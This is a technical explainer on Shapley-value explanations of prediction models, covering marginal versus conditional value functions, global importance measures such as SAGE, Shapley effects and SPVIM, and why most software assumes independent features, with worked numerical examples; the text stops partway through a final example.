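# Global Shapley value explanations and the assumption that features are independent

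## What is a Shapley value, and how can a model be run without some of its features?

A Shapley value is one party's share of a total that several parties produced together. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of groups whose members can gain by cooperating, and machine learning researchers use it to explain prediction models. Here the total is a quantity tied to a model, such as a single prediction, and the parties are the model's inputs. A local Shapley value is an input's share of one prediction, while a global Shapley value describes an input's importance across a whole dataset.

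Calculating a Shapley value requires the model's output when only some of the inputs are known, but most trained models cannot run with inputs missing. Most software fills in the missing inputs as if they were independent of the known ones, although in most real datasets they are not. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and whether it is a fault at all.

### The game and the formula

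A cooperative game has a set of players and a value function $v$, which gives every coalition (every subset of the players) a number for what its members can achieve together. Lloyd Shapley (1953), in *A Value for n-Person Games*, worked out what a single player's part in such a game is worth. The definition in Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, is the easiest to use. The players join one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and a player's Shapley value is the average amount by which $v$ rises when that player joins.

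One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves, where a pair sells for one dollar and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose two people each own a right glove and a third owns a left glove. The owner of the left glove adds a dollar by joining second or third and nothing by joining first, so her value, averaged over the six possible orders, is 2/3 of a dollar. Each owner of a right glove adds a dollar only by joining second, immediately after the owner of the left glove. This happens in one of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/6. The three values add up to one dollar.

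Now replace the traders with a model. A prediction model is a function $f$ that takes a list of inputs, known as features, and returns a number: income, age and past defaults go in, say, and an estimated risk of default comes out. The features are the players. A coalition $S$ is the set of features whose values are known in one step of the calculation, and the rest are the withheld features. To explain a single prediction, $v(S)$ should be the output one would expect from knowing only the features in $S$. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

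$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all $d!$ orderings and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the ordering $\pi$.

Many orderings put the same features ahead of $i$, so the sum repeats itself. A given coalition $S$ comes first, with $i$ directly after it, in exactly $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ orderings: arrange the members of $S$, place $i$, arrange the others. Collecting the repeats gives the second standard form, a weighted sum over coalitions:

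$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of features. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, the two coalitions of one other feature have 1/6 each, and the coalition of both others has 1/3. Every coalition size has the same total weight. The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Beyond that, people usually sample orderings or coalitions at random.

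Going through all the coalitions can reveal the influence of features that look irrelevant when each is blanked out in turn. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010), an early application of the Shapley value to single predictions, shows this with a model that returns 1 if either of two binary features is 1. At the point (1, 1), hiding either feature alone leaves the output certain to be 1 because of the other, so both look irrelevant. The Shapley calculation avoids this because it also includes the coalition in which neither feature is known. If all four input combinations are equally likely, the expected output for that coalition is 3/4. Whichever feature comes first raises this to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orderings, so each gets 1/8, and together they account for the whole rise of 1/4.

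### The axioms

Shapley started from properties that a fair division ought to have and proved that only one division has them all. He used three axioms. Recent authors, Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, among them, usually list four, since they separate two properties that Shapley had combined:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one. For a single prediction, this is the gap between that prediction and the model's average prediction.
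- Symmetry: two features that would add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of others, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares.

Sarpong and Commey give the proof that the Shapley value is unique. It starts with games in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of a particular team and 0 otherwise. Players outside the team are dummies and get nothing. Players inside it are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the 1 equally. Any game that gives the empty coalition zero is a weighted sum of these team games, so linearity fixes each player's share in every such game.

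The theorem takes $v$ as given, though, so it doesn't determine what $v(S)$ should be for a machine-learning model. The methods differ in how they define $v(S)$.

### Standing in for the withheld features

One could train a separate model for every coalition of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did this before 2010, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes an older method for linear regression that does the same. With 20 features, this requires about a million models. The shares also describe that whole family of models, but the user probably wanted to know about the one in use.

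An approach that takes less computation is to give each withheld feature a fixed reference value, such as zero or its mean, but the result then depends on the reference. Sarpong and Commey use the model $x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1) as a running example. With the reference (0, 0), changing only one feature to 1 leaves the output at 0, so each feature gets 1/2. With the reference (1, 0), the first feature is already 1, so the second gets all the credit.

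The more common approach is to keep the one trained model and average its output over many possible values of the withheld features. That requires a distribution to average over, and there are two main candidates. Write $x_S$ for the known values at the point under study, and $X_{\bar S}$ for the withheld features, treated as random. The marginal value function is

$$v(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

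where the withheld features follow their ordinary distribution in the data, whatever the known values happen to be. The conditional value function is

$$v(S) = E\left[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

where the withheld features follow their distribution among cases that share the known values. Both average the same function. They differ only in how much weight each possible filling-in gets.

Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of bedrooms, and we know that a house has 40 square metres but withhold its bedroom count. The marginal version takes the bedroom count from any other house in the data, combines it with the 40 square metres, runs the model, and averages the output over many such houses. Some of these combinations will be absurd, such as a 40-square-metre house with seven bedrooms. The conditional version uses only bedroom counts that occur in houses of 40 square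 metres. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the most literal way to do this, which is to keep the rows of the dataset that match the point exactly on the known features and average the model's output over them. With continuous features, the only matching row is often the point itself, so the conditional version needs some way to estimate the dependence between the features.

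The marginal version preserves the joint distribution of the withheld features, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. It breaks only the link between those features and the known ones. Some methods also break the links among the withheld features by drawing each one separately. The 2010 method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko averaged over all possible combinations of values as if they were equally likely.

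Lundberg and Lee's paper gave the field the name SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. They defined SHAP values with the conditional value function, but to compute them they assumed independent features and used the marginal one. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, had already started from a conditional definition and assumed independent features for the calculation. Olsen and Christensen call the conditional formulation standard, which is a fair description of the definition but less so of what most software computes.

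Papers use different names for the marginal and conditional versions. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational", and *RKHS-SHAP* (2021) does the same. "Interventional" comes from the study of causality. Setting a model's input by hand changes nothing about its other inputs, whereas observing a feature's value is evidence about the features related to it. Other authors call the two versions "off-manifold" and "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region in which real data lie. Sundararajan and Najmi call the marginal version "random baseline Shapley" and the conditional version "conditional expectations Shapley". The name most likely to mislead is "interventional conditional expectation", which Chen and colleagues and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data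 via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) both use for the marginal average, even though that average doesn't condition the withheld features on anything.

### One prediction by hand

Take a model with two features that uses only the first:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1$$

Both features have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and their correlation is 0.8. The point to explain is (1, 1), where the prediction is 2. With two features there are four coalitions.

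When neither feature is known, the expected output is $2E[X_1] = 0$ in either version. When both are known, it is the prediction itself, 2. When only $x_1$ is known, it is also 2 in either version, because the model's output doesn't depend on the value filled in for $x_2$.

The remaining coalition is the one where only $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is withheld. In the marginal version $x_1$ keeps its ordinary mean of 0, so $v(\{2\}) = 0$. In the conditional version, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ changes what to expect of $x_1$. For normal variables the conditional mean is

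$$E[X_1\mid X_2=x_2] = \mu_1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_2)}\,(x_2-\mu_2)$$

with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the two means. Here this comes to $0 + (0.8/1)(1-0) = 0.8$. The model doubles it, so $v(\{2\}) = 1.6$.

| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1.6 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

There are two orderings to average over. In the marginal version, if $x_1$ joins first it adds 2 − 0 = 2, and $x_2$ then adds 2 − 2 = 0. If $x_2$ joins first it adds 0 − 0 = 0, and $x_1$ then adds 2 − 0 = 2. The averages are

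$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2+2) = 2,\qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0+0) = 0$$

In the conditional version nothing changes when $x_1$ joins first: it adds 2 and $x_2$ adds 0. But if $x_2$ joins first it adds 1.6 − 0 = 1.6, which leaves only 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 for $x_1$. Now the averages are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2+0.4) = 1.2,\qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0+1.6) = 0.8$$

The marginal version gives (2, 0) and the conditional version gives (1.2, 0.8). Both pairs add up to 2, as efficiency requires. The same steps for a general point $(a, b)$ and correlation $\rho$ give conditional shares of $2a-\rho b$ and $\rho b$. At (1, −1) with the same correlation as before, the shares are 2.8 and −0.8. The low value of $x_2$ predicts a low $x_1$, so $x_2$ gets a negative share and $x_1$ gets a larger one because its value is higher than predicted.

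Here the model does not use $x_2$, so changing it while holding $x_1$ fixed leaves the output unchanged. Yet the conditional version gives $x_2$ 40% of the prediction. This does not violate the dummy axiom because, as Sundararajan and Najmi explain, the axioms apply to the value function $v$, and a property of the model $f$ need not carry over to $v$. In the conditional game, $x_2$ adds 1.6 to the empty coalition, so it is not a dummy. Janzing and colleagues give a starker example, with two binary features that are always equal, each value having probability 1/2, and a model that returns the first feature. When both features are 1, the conditional version gives each 1/4, while the marginal version gives 1/2 to the first and nothing to the second. Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional result plainly wrong, while Chen and colleagues think it is the right answer to a different question.

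### When the two versions agree

If the withheld features are independent of the known ones, the choice makes no difference. The conditional value function can be rewritten in two steps:

$$E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S] = E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S] = E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

The first step substitutes the known values, which is always valid. The second step drops the condition, which is valid under independence because the known values then carry no information about the withheld ones. The result is the marginal value function. If this holds for every coalition, the two versions have the same $v$ and therefore the same Shapley values. In the worked example, when the correlation is 0, $v(\{2\})$ is 0 in both columns and both versions give (2, 0).

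Chen and colleagues tested a slightly larger model, $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, at the point (1, 1, 1), with normal features of mean zero. When the features were independent, the marginal and conditional versions both gave shares of 1, 2 and 3. When they introduced correlation, the conditional shares of the correlated features moved closer together. Correlation does not change the marginal shares of a linear model, because each share is the feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean.

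Sarpong and Commey write that the two value functions agree only when the features are mutually independent. This is true if they must agree for every possible model, but for a particular model they can agree even when the features are dependent. Suppose two features are the coordinates of a point on a circle around the origin, with all points equally likely, and the model adds them. The features are dependent, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. But those two values are equal and opposite, so their average is 0, which is also the feature's ordinary mean, and the two value functions agree. If the model squares one of the features before adding them, the two value functions differ.

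## What do the different global Shapley values measure?

To find out which features matter across a whole dataset, one can calculate local Shapley values for many data points and summarise them. One can also define a game whose total is a property of the whole dataset, such as the variance of the model's predictions or how much better the model predicts than a constant guess, and divide that total among the features. The two approaches can give very different results, even when the features are independent and the marginal and conditional versions therefore agree.

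### Summaries of local values

The obvious summary is the plain average, but it is zero for every feature. In the conditional version this is easy to see. Averaged over all data points, $E[f(X)\mid X_S]$ equals the mean prediction whatever $S$ is, so on average no feature adds anything to any coalition. The marginal version takes one more step. There the average value of a coalition is

$$\bar v(S) = E\left[f(X_S, X'_{\bar S})\right]$$

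where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the data. Swapping the names of the two draws turns $S$ into its complement, so a coalition always has the same average value as the set of features outside it. Now take any ordering of the features and its reverse. Whatever a feature adds to $\bar v$ when it joins in one, it subtracts in the other, and the two cancel. A feature that determines the output completely gets the same zero as one that does nothing.

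People therefore remove the sign before averaging. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, name two summaries as the most common, mean absolute SHAP and mean squared SHAP:

$$E\left|\phi_i(X)\right| \qquad\text{and}\qquad E\left[\phi_i(X)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi_i(x)$ is the local Shapley value of feature $i$ at the point $x$. The mean absolute and mean squared values require only a model and a way to compute local values, not the true outcomes. The mean absolute value is in the units of the prediction, so for a model of house prices it is an amount of money. Squaring gives more weight to large, rare effects. Suppose one feature shifts every prediction by 1, up or down, while another shifts 5% of predictions by 10 and does not affect the rest. Their mean absolute values are 1 and 0.5, but their mean squared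 values are 1 and 5, so the two measures rank the features in opposite orders.

Neither the mean absolute nor the mean squared Shapley values divide a fixed total among the features. Efficiency fixes the sum of the signed values at each point, but the absolute values can add up to more because positive and negative values no longer cancel. The mean squared values add up to the variance of the output if the features are independent and the model is a sum of functions of one feature each. An interaction breaks this equality, even with independent features. For the model $x_1x_2$ with independent standard normal features, each local Shapley value is $x_1x_2/2$ and each mean squared value is 1/4, so they add up to 1/2, while the variance of the output is 1.

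### Dividing the variance of the output

Shapley effects divide that variance exactly. The statistician Art Owen proposed them in 2014 for sensitivity analysis, the field that traces uncertainty in the output of a simulation back to its inputs. The value function is

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\left(E[f(X)\mid X_S]\right)$$

The inner expectation is the best guess at the model's output, in terms of squared error, for someone who knows only the features in $S$. The variance of this guess ranges from zero, when those features carry no information about the output and the guess is always the mean, to the full variance of the output, when they determine it. The shares add up to $\mathrm{Var}(f(X))$, and *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) divides the shares by this variance so that they add up to one. No share can be negative, since learning one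 more feature never reduces the variance of the best guess.

When features are independent, each one receives the variance of its own separate effect plus an equal share of the variance of every interaction it takes part in. For example, $x_1 + x_2x_3$ with independent standard normal features has variance 2, of which $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 1/2 each. When features are dependent, the shares mix the effects of interaction and dependence. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, list the inability to tell the two apart as one of the method's limits.

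Shapley effects require the model and the joint distribution of its inputs, but again no true outcomes. In engineering there may be none to compare with, because the engineer wants to understand the simulation itself. Monteiro and colleagues study what makes critical systems fail, in fields such as aerospace. They replace the output with an indicator that is 1 when the output exceeds a failure threshold and 0 otherwise, and divide the indicator's variance among the inputs. An input that accounts for most of the output's variance can still have little to do with failure.

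### Dividing the accuracy

None of these measures depends on whether the model's predictions are accurate. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a basic distinction between global games. In its sensitivity game, the total is the variance of the model's output, and the shares describe importance for the prediction. In its risk game, the value of a coalition depends on the model's expected loss, where a loss is a penalty for error such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and the shares describe importance for performance.

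SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, is of the latter kind. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, begin with the restricted model $f_S(x_S) = E[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S]$, which is the conditional value function for a single prediction. With $Y$ for the true outcome and $\ell$ for the loss, the SAGE game is

$$v(S) = E\left[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\right] - E\left[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\right]$$

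The first term is the loss from always predicting the model's mean output, and the second is the loss when the prediction uses only the features in $S$. SAGE values therefore add up to the reduction in loss from using the model instead of its mean prediction. Computing them requires a dataset with outcomes. Replacing $f_S$ with the marginal average gives marginal SAGE, which the sampling algorithm of Covert and colleagues computes in their experiments. Its values have the same sum, because the two versions of $f_S$ are equal when $S$ contains all the features or none.

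SAGE is also an average of local Shapley values, though of the loss instead of the prediction. For a single case $(x, y)$, consider the game

$$v_{x,y}(S) = \ell(f_\varnothing, y) - \ell(f_S(x_S), y)$$

Averaging this game over all cases gives the SAGE game, so by linearity, averaging a feature's Shapley values gives its SAGE value. A plain average is informative here because the sign has a fixed meaning. A positive Shapley value means that the feature, averaged over the orderings, brought the prediction closer to the truth.

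Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, use the same idea for classifiers without a separate loss function. Let $f_y(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to class $y$. For each case they compute local Shapley values for the probability of the class that the case really belongs to, and then average:

$$\Phi_i = E\left[\phi_i(f_Y, X)\right], \qquad \sum_i \Phi_i = E\left[f_Y(X)\right] - E\left[f_{Y'}(X)\right]$$

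Here $Y'$ is a label drawn at random, independently of $X$. The first term of the sum is the accuracy of labels drawn from the model's predicted probabilities. The second is the accuracy when predictions are paired with labels at random. With two equally common classes, the second term is 1/2, so if the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on average, the features' Shapley values add up to 0.4.

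This measure is SAGE with one minus the probability of the true class as the loss. It depends on the label varying from case to case. A regression model's raw prediction doesn't depend on the label, so applying the same average to it would give the plain average again, and every feature would get zero.

### A feature that moves the output and adds error

The difference between output and accuracy shows up in a model that has learned something false. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal features, and suppose that

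$$Y = 2x_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad f(x_1,x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$$

where the noise has mean zero and is independent of the features. The outcome has nothing to do with $x_2$, but the model uses it anyway. The local Shapley values are $2x_1$ and $x_2$. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, so mean absolute SHAP is about 1.60 for $x_1$ and 0.80 for $x_2$. Mean squared SHAP and the Shapley effects (before dividing by the variance) are both 4 and 1.

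For SAGE with squared loss, write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise. It appears in every expected loss and cancels out of $v$.

| Known features | Prediction | Expected loss | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | $4+\sigma^2$ | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | $2x_1$ | $\sigma^2$ | 4 |
| $x_2$ only | $x_2$ | $5+\sigma^2$ | −1 |
| both | $2x_1+x_2$ | $1+\sigma^2$ | 3 |

$x_1$ contributes 4 and $x_2$ contributes −1 regardless of which feature is added first, so these are their SAGE values. They sum to 3, the model's improvement over a constant guess.

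Mean absolute SHAP correctly shows that $x_2$ influences this model, since changing $x_2$ changes the prediction, and SAGE correctly shows that this influence makes the predictions worse. Someone whose loan application the model turned down would want to know about the influence, while a developer deciding which features to drop would care more about the SAGE value of −1.

The negative value is an average over cases, and the value for an individual case can be positive. For example, when $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and there is no noise, the outcome is 2 and the prediction is 3. If $x_2$ joins second, it raises the squared error from 0 to 1. If it joins first, it moves the prediction from 0 to 1, closer to the outcome, and cuts the squared error from 4 to 1. Its share of the loss reduction for this case is the average over the two orders, which is +1.

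Covert and colleagues used the connection between SAGE values and accuracy to find faults in data. They took a model trained on records of a bank's marketing campaign and shifted the month by one in a test set, as a coding error might. Accuracy fell, and the month's SAGE value was much lower than on the intact data. They got a similarly clear signal when they recorded the length of calls in seconds or hours instead of minutes. A measure based on outputs alone could show that predictions had changed, but not that they had become worse.

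### The best model for each subset

One could also leave the trained model out of the definition altogether. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, do this with a measure they call SPVIM, the Shapley population variable importance measure. Let $V(f)$ be some measure of how well a function $f$ predicts the outcome in the population, such as classification accuracy or $R^2$, the proportion of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. Their value function is

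$$v(S) = \max_{f\in\mathcal F_S} V(f)$$

where $\mathcal F_S$ contains the functions that use only the features in $S$. The shares add up to the predictiveness of the best model with all features minus that of the best model with none. They cannot be negative, because the best model with an extra feature is free to ignore it.

In the example, the best prediction from $x_1$ is $2x_1$ and the best prediction from $x_2$ alone is 0. If we measure predictive power by the reduction in squared error, SPVIM gives 4 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The −1 came from a fault in the model, so it does not appear in SPVIM, which depends only on the population.

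| Measure | What the shares add up to | Outcomes needed? | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | no fixed total | no | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared SHAP | no fixed total in general | no | 4 | 1 |
| Shapley effects | variance of the output | no | 4 | 1 |
| SAGE, squared loss | the model's reduction in loss | yes | 4 | −1 |
| SPVIM, squared loss | the best possible reduction in loss | yes | 4 | 0 |

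SPVIM takes far more computation to estimate. The best model for a subset of features is unknown, so one has to approximate it by training a model on those features. Williamson and Feng prove that a random sample of subsets is enough if its size grows in proportion to the number of observations, but one still has to train a model for each distinct subset in the sample. The estimates can also fall slightly below zero, although the true values cannot. When Williamson and Feng predicted deaths in intensive care, different machine learning algorithms gave similar importance values, as one would hope, because SPVIM describes the population and not any one model.

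### How the measures are related

Suppose we grade a model against its own output, so that $Y$ in the SAGE game becomes $f(X)$. With squared loss the game is

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}(f(X)) - E\left[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_S)\right] = \mathrm{Var}\left(E[f(X)\mid X_S]\right)$$

The first term is the squared error of the mean prediction, and the second is the error that remains when the features in $S$ are known. The last step uses the law of total variance, which splits a variance into the part that known features explain and the part that remains. The result is the game whose Shapley values are the Shapley effects. For this reason, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which classifies explanation methods by the model behaviour they explain, describes Shapley effects as explaining a loss over the dataset, measured against the model's output.

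The two also agree, with $Y$ left unchanged, if the loss is squared error and the model is the best possible one, $f(x) = E[Y\mid X=x]$. Averaging this model over the withheld features, given the known ones, produces $E[Y\mid X_S]$, the best possible prediction from the features in $S$. SAGE then has the same value function as Shapley effects, and also as SPVIM with squared loss.

For classification the corresponding result involves information. Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. The optimal classifier under this loss predicts the true probabilities $p(y\mid x)$, and its conditional average over the withheld features is $p(y\mid x_S)$, again optimal for the subset. The expected loss of that restricted model is the entropy $H(Y\mid X_S)$, a measure of the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once the features in $S$ are known.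 The SAGE game is therefore

$$v(S) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X_S) = I(Y; X_S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. When feature $i$ joins $S$ it adds $I(Y; X_i\mid X_S)$, the further reduction for someone who already knows the features in $S$. This gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\; I(Y; X_i\mid X_S)$$

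For an optimal classifier, conditional SAGE is a weighted average of conditional mutual information. *Model independent feature attributions* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) gives an example in which two independent binary features are each 1 half the time, and the outcome is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither feature alone carries information about the outcome, so checking them one at a time would find nothing, but the two together determine it. Whichever feature becomes known second supplies one bit, so each has a SAGE value of half a bit.

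The measure of Frye and colleagues also divides variance among the features if the classifier predicts the true probabilities. Their conditional game then becomes $\sum_y \mathrm{Var}(p(y\mid X_S))$, and the measure gives the same values as computing Shapley effects for the probability of each class and adding them up.

These links also determine when a value can be negative. Shapley effects and SPVIM are never negative. Conditional SAGE is never negative for an optimal model under squared error or cross-entropy, because more information cannot increase such a model's expected loss. Trained models are rarely optimal, which is why the example has a value of −1. The links also depend on conditional averaging, which Covert and colleagues point out is the only way of handling withheld features that turns an optimal model into an optimal model for every subset. When features are dependent, marginal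 SAGE can be negative even for a model that makes no errors, as Frye and colleagues found with a decision tree that fit its data exactly.

### Model, learner or data

A sentence such as "income is the most important feature" leaves open what the importance belongs to. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a paper on a software package for measuring feature importance, distinguish three possible targets:

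- A fitted model: how one fixed model uses its features.
- A learner: how much the models that a training procedure produces rely on each feature, across the different training sets of a given size that it might have received.
- The data-generating process: how the features relate to the outcome in the population, which one studies through the best possible prediction function.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen had drawn similar lines in 2021, between Shapley values within a model, between models, and independent of any model.

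In the earlier example, the SAGE value of $x_2$ depends on whether we are explaining the fitted model, the learner or the data-generating process. Suppose the mistaken model came from a linear regression that estimated a coefficient $b$ for $x_2$. Repeating the table with $b$ in place of 1 gives $x_2$ a SAGE value of $-b^2$, which is −1 for the fitted model, where $b = 1$. If we train the regression many times on fresh samples of 100 cases, with a noise variance of 1, $b$ is usually small and the SAGE value averages about −0.01. This average is the value for the learner, and it moves toward 0 as the samples grow. For the data-generating process, the value is exactly 0.

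The name of a measure doesn't always identify its target. Mean absolute SHAP usually describes a fitted model, but Whitehouse and colleagues apply the same formula to the unknown function $E[Y\mid X=x]$ and estimate the result from data. In the example, this would give 1.60 and 0. They call this target "model-agnostic", a term that elsewhere means only that a method works with any type of model. They also say that SAGE and SPVIM share a value function, the predictiveness of the best model for each subset. This is true of SAGE only in the optimal cases above, because in general SAGE uses the fitted model, including its errors.

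Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, argue that most importance measures are ultimately meant to describe the data-generating process. On their view the model is a stand-in for an unknown function, so its errors are a problem for estimation and don't belong in the definition of importance. They support this with a simpler measure, the total Sobol' index, which compares the best prediction from all features with the best prediction from all but one. Under squared loss they express it as:

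- the average squared difference between the two predictions;
- the rise in error after training a new model without the feature;
- the rise in error after averaging the full model over the feature's conditional distribution.

These are all equal, although the first looks like a measure of output and the others look like measures of accuracy. Reyero Lobo and colleagues conclude that the distinction between variance-based and loss-based measures is artificial.

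That is correct for the best possible model, for which Shapley effects and SAGE are also equal, but the equality may not hold for other models. For the fitted model in the example, the output-based measures give $x_2$ a positive value and SAGE gives it a negative one, and this disagreement reveals the model's mistake. Someone studying a disease can reasonably treat the model as a stand-in for the disease, but an auditor examining a credit model in use needs to know what that model does, errors included.

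Experiments can partly show how well a fitted model serves as a stand-in. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from ten yes-or-no features whether people had used LSD. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values from the accuracies of those forests. These values agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest. This was an easy case because, with only ten yes-or-no features, the data contain enough matching rows to estimate the conditional distributions directly.

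Covert and colleagues ran a looser test on five datasets. They retrained models on thousands of random subsets of features and checked whether the sum of the included features' marginal SAGE values correlated with each retrained model's performance. The correlation was 0.99 for the bank data, 0.98 for bicycle rentals, 0.96 for credit quality and 0.86 for breast cancer subtypes, but only 0.49 for images of handwritten digits, where each of 784 pixels is a feature. A much simpler method, shuffling one feature at a time and recording the rise in loss, gave the same correlations to two decimal places, so the test provides little evidence about the benefit of going through all the coalitions.

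## Why do most tools treat features as independent?

The conditional version requires knowing which feature values tend to occur together. A trained model doesn't contain this information, because it is only a function from feature values to an output. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a practical reason for assuming independence, and adds that the assumption makes exact Shapley values easy to compute for some models.

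### One conditional distribution for every coalition

With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions, and all but the empty and the full one require their own conditional distribution. The bank marketing data that Covert and colleagues used has 16 features, and therefore 65,536 coalitions, but only 45,211 records. Each conditional distribution also changes with the values of the known features.

Looking up matching rows rarely works with continuous features, and with other kinds it soon fails as more features are known. If each known feature cuts the number of matching rows to a tenth, three known features leave about 45 of the bank's records, and five leave fewer than one on average. The alternative is to estimate the conditional distributions with another statistical model, which takes time and adds its own errors.

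Marginal sampling avoids all this because it needs only existing rows of data. Each input it creates is a spliced point, which combines one data point's values for the known features with another's values for the withheld features. The same few hundred rows can be reused for every coalition and every point.

### The SAGE algorithm

The sampling algorithm for SAGE shows how small the change is in code. It starts by computing the model's average prediction over the data. Then it makes $n$ passes through these steps:

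1. Draw a labelled case $(x, y)$ and a random ordering of the features.
2. Compute the loss of the average prediction for this case. No feature is known yet.
3. Add the next feature in the ordering to the coalition $S$.
4. Draw $m$ sets of values for the features that are still withheld. The definition of SAGE calls for draws from $p(X_{\bar S}\mid X_S=x_S)$, and this is where the marginal version substitutes $p(X_{\bar S})$.
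5. Run the model on the $m$ completed inputs, average the predictions, and compute the loss of that average.
6. Credit the feature just added with the drop in loss, then go back to step 3 until every feature is known.

A feature's estimated SAGE value is its average credit over the $n$ passes.

The earlier model is $f = 2x_1$, with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8. Suppose a pass draws the case (1, 1), with outcome 2, and adds $x_2$ first. The average prediction is 0, so the squared error starts at 4. With marginal draws and a large $m$, adding $x_2$ leaves the average prediction at 0, so $x_2$ gets no credit and $x_1$ gets all 4. With conditional draws, adding $x_2$ moves the average prediction to 1.6 and reduces the loss to 0.16, so $x_2$ gets 3.84 and $x_1$ gets 0.16.

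Covert and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the conditional SAGE values if the draws in step 4 come from the true conditional distribution and both $n$ and $m$ grow. With marginal draws, the algorithm converges to the marginal SAGE values instead. They regard the marginal draws in their own experiments as an approximation and encourage work that would make it unnecessary. Other researchers prefer the marginal version on principle.

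Each pass takes about $d \times m$ model evaluations. Covert and colleagues used 512 background rows for the bank data, or about 8,200 evaluations per pass, and 128 rows for the images of digits, or about 100,000. The variance of the estimates falls in proportion to $1/n$. They suggest stopping once the largest standard error is below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. However, more passes don't make up for a small $m$. With squared loss, averaging over $m$ independent draws raises the expected loss by the variance of the predictions across draws divided by $m$, regardless of $n$.

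SAGE is an average of local Shapley values of the loss, so one could also compute the local values separately for each case and average them. Covert and colleagues found that this took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations, a factor roughly equal to the size of the dataset. Estimating each local value precisely takes many feature orderings per case, whereas SAGE uses one ordering each time it draws a case, and the errors average out across cases. The comparison somewhat disfavors the local method because Covert and colleagues required each local explanation to converge, and they acknowledge that a looser criterion would narrow the gap. The saving comes from spreading the orderings over many cases, not from assuming that features are independent.

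### Joint draws, separate draws and means

Three simplifications are common. The mildest, marginal sampling, draws the withheld features together as whole rows and ignores only their dependence on the known features. Drawing each withheld feature separately also ignores the dependence among the withheld features. Replacing the withheld features with their means ignores their spread as well, which is harmless only if the model is linear in them.

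A model with a square and an interaction shows the difference. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1^2 + x_1x_2$$

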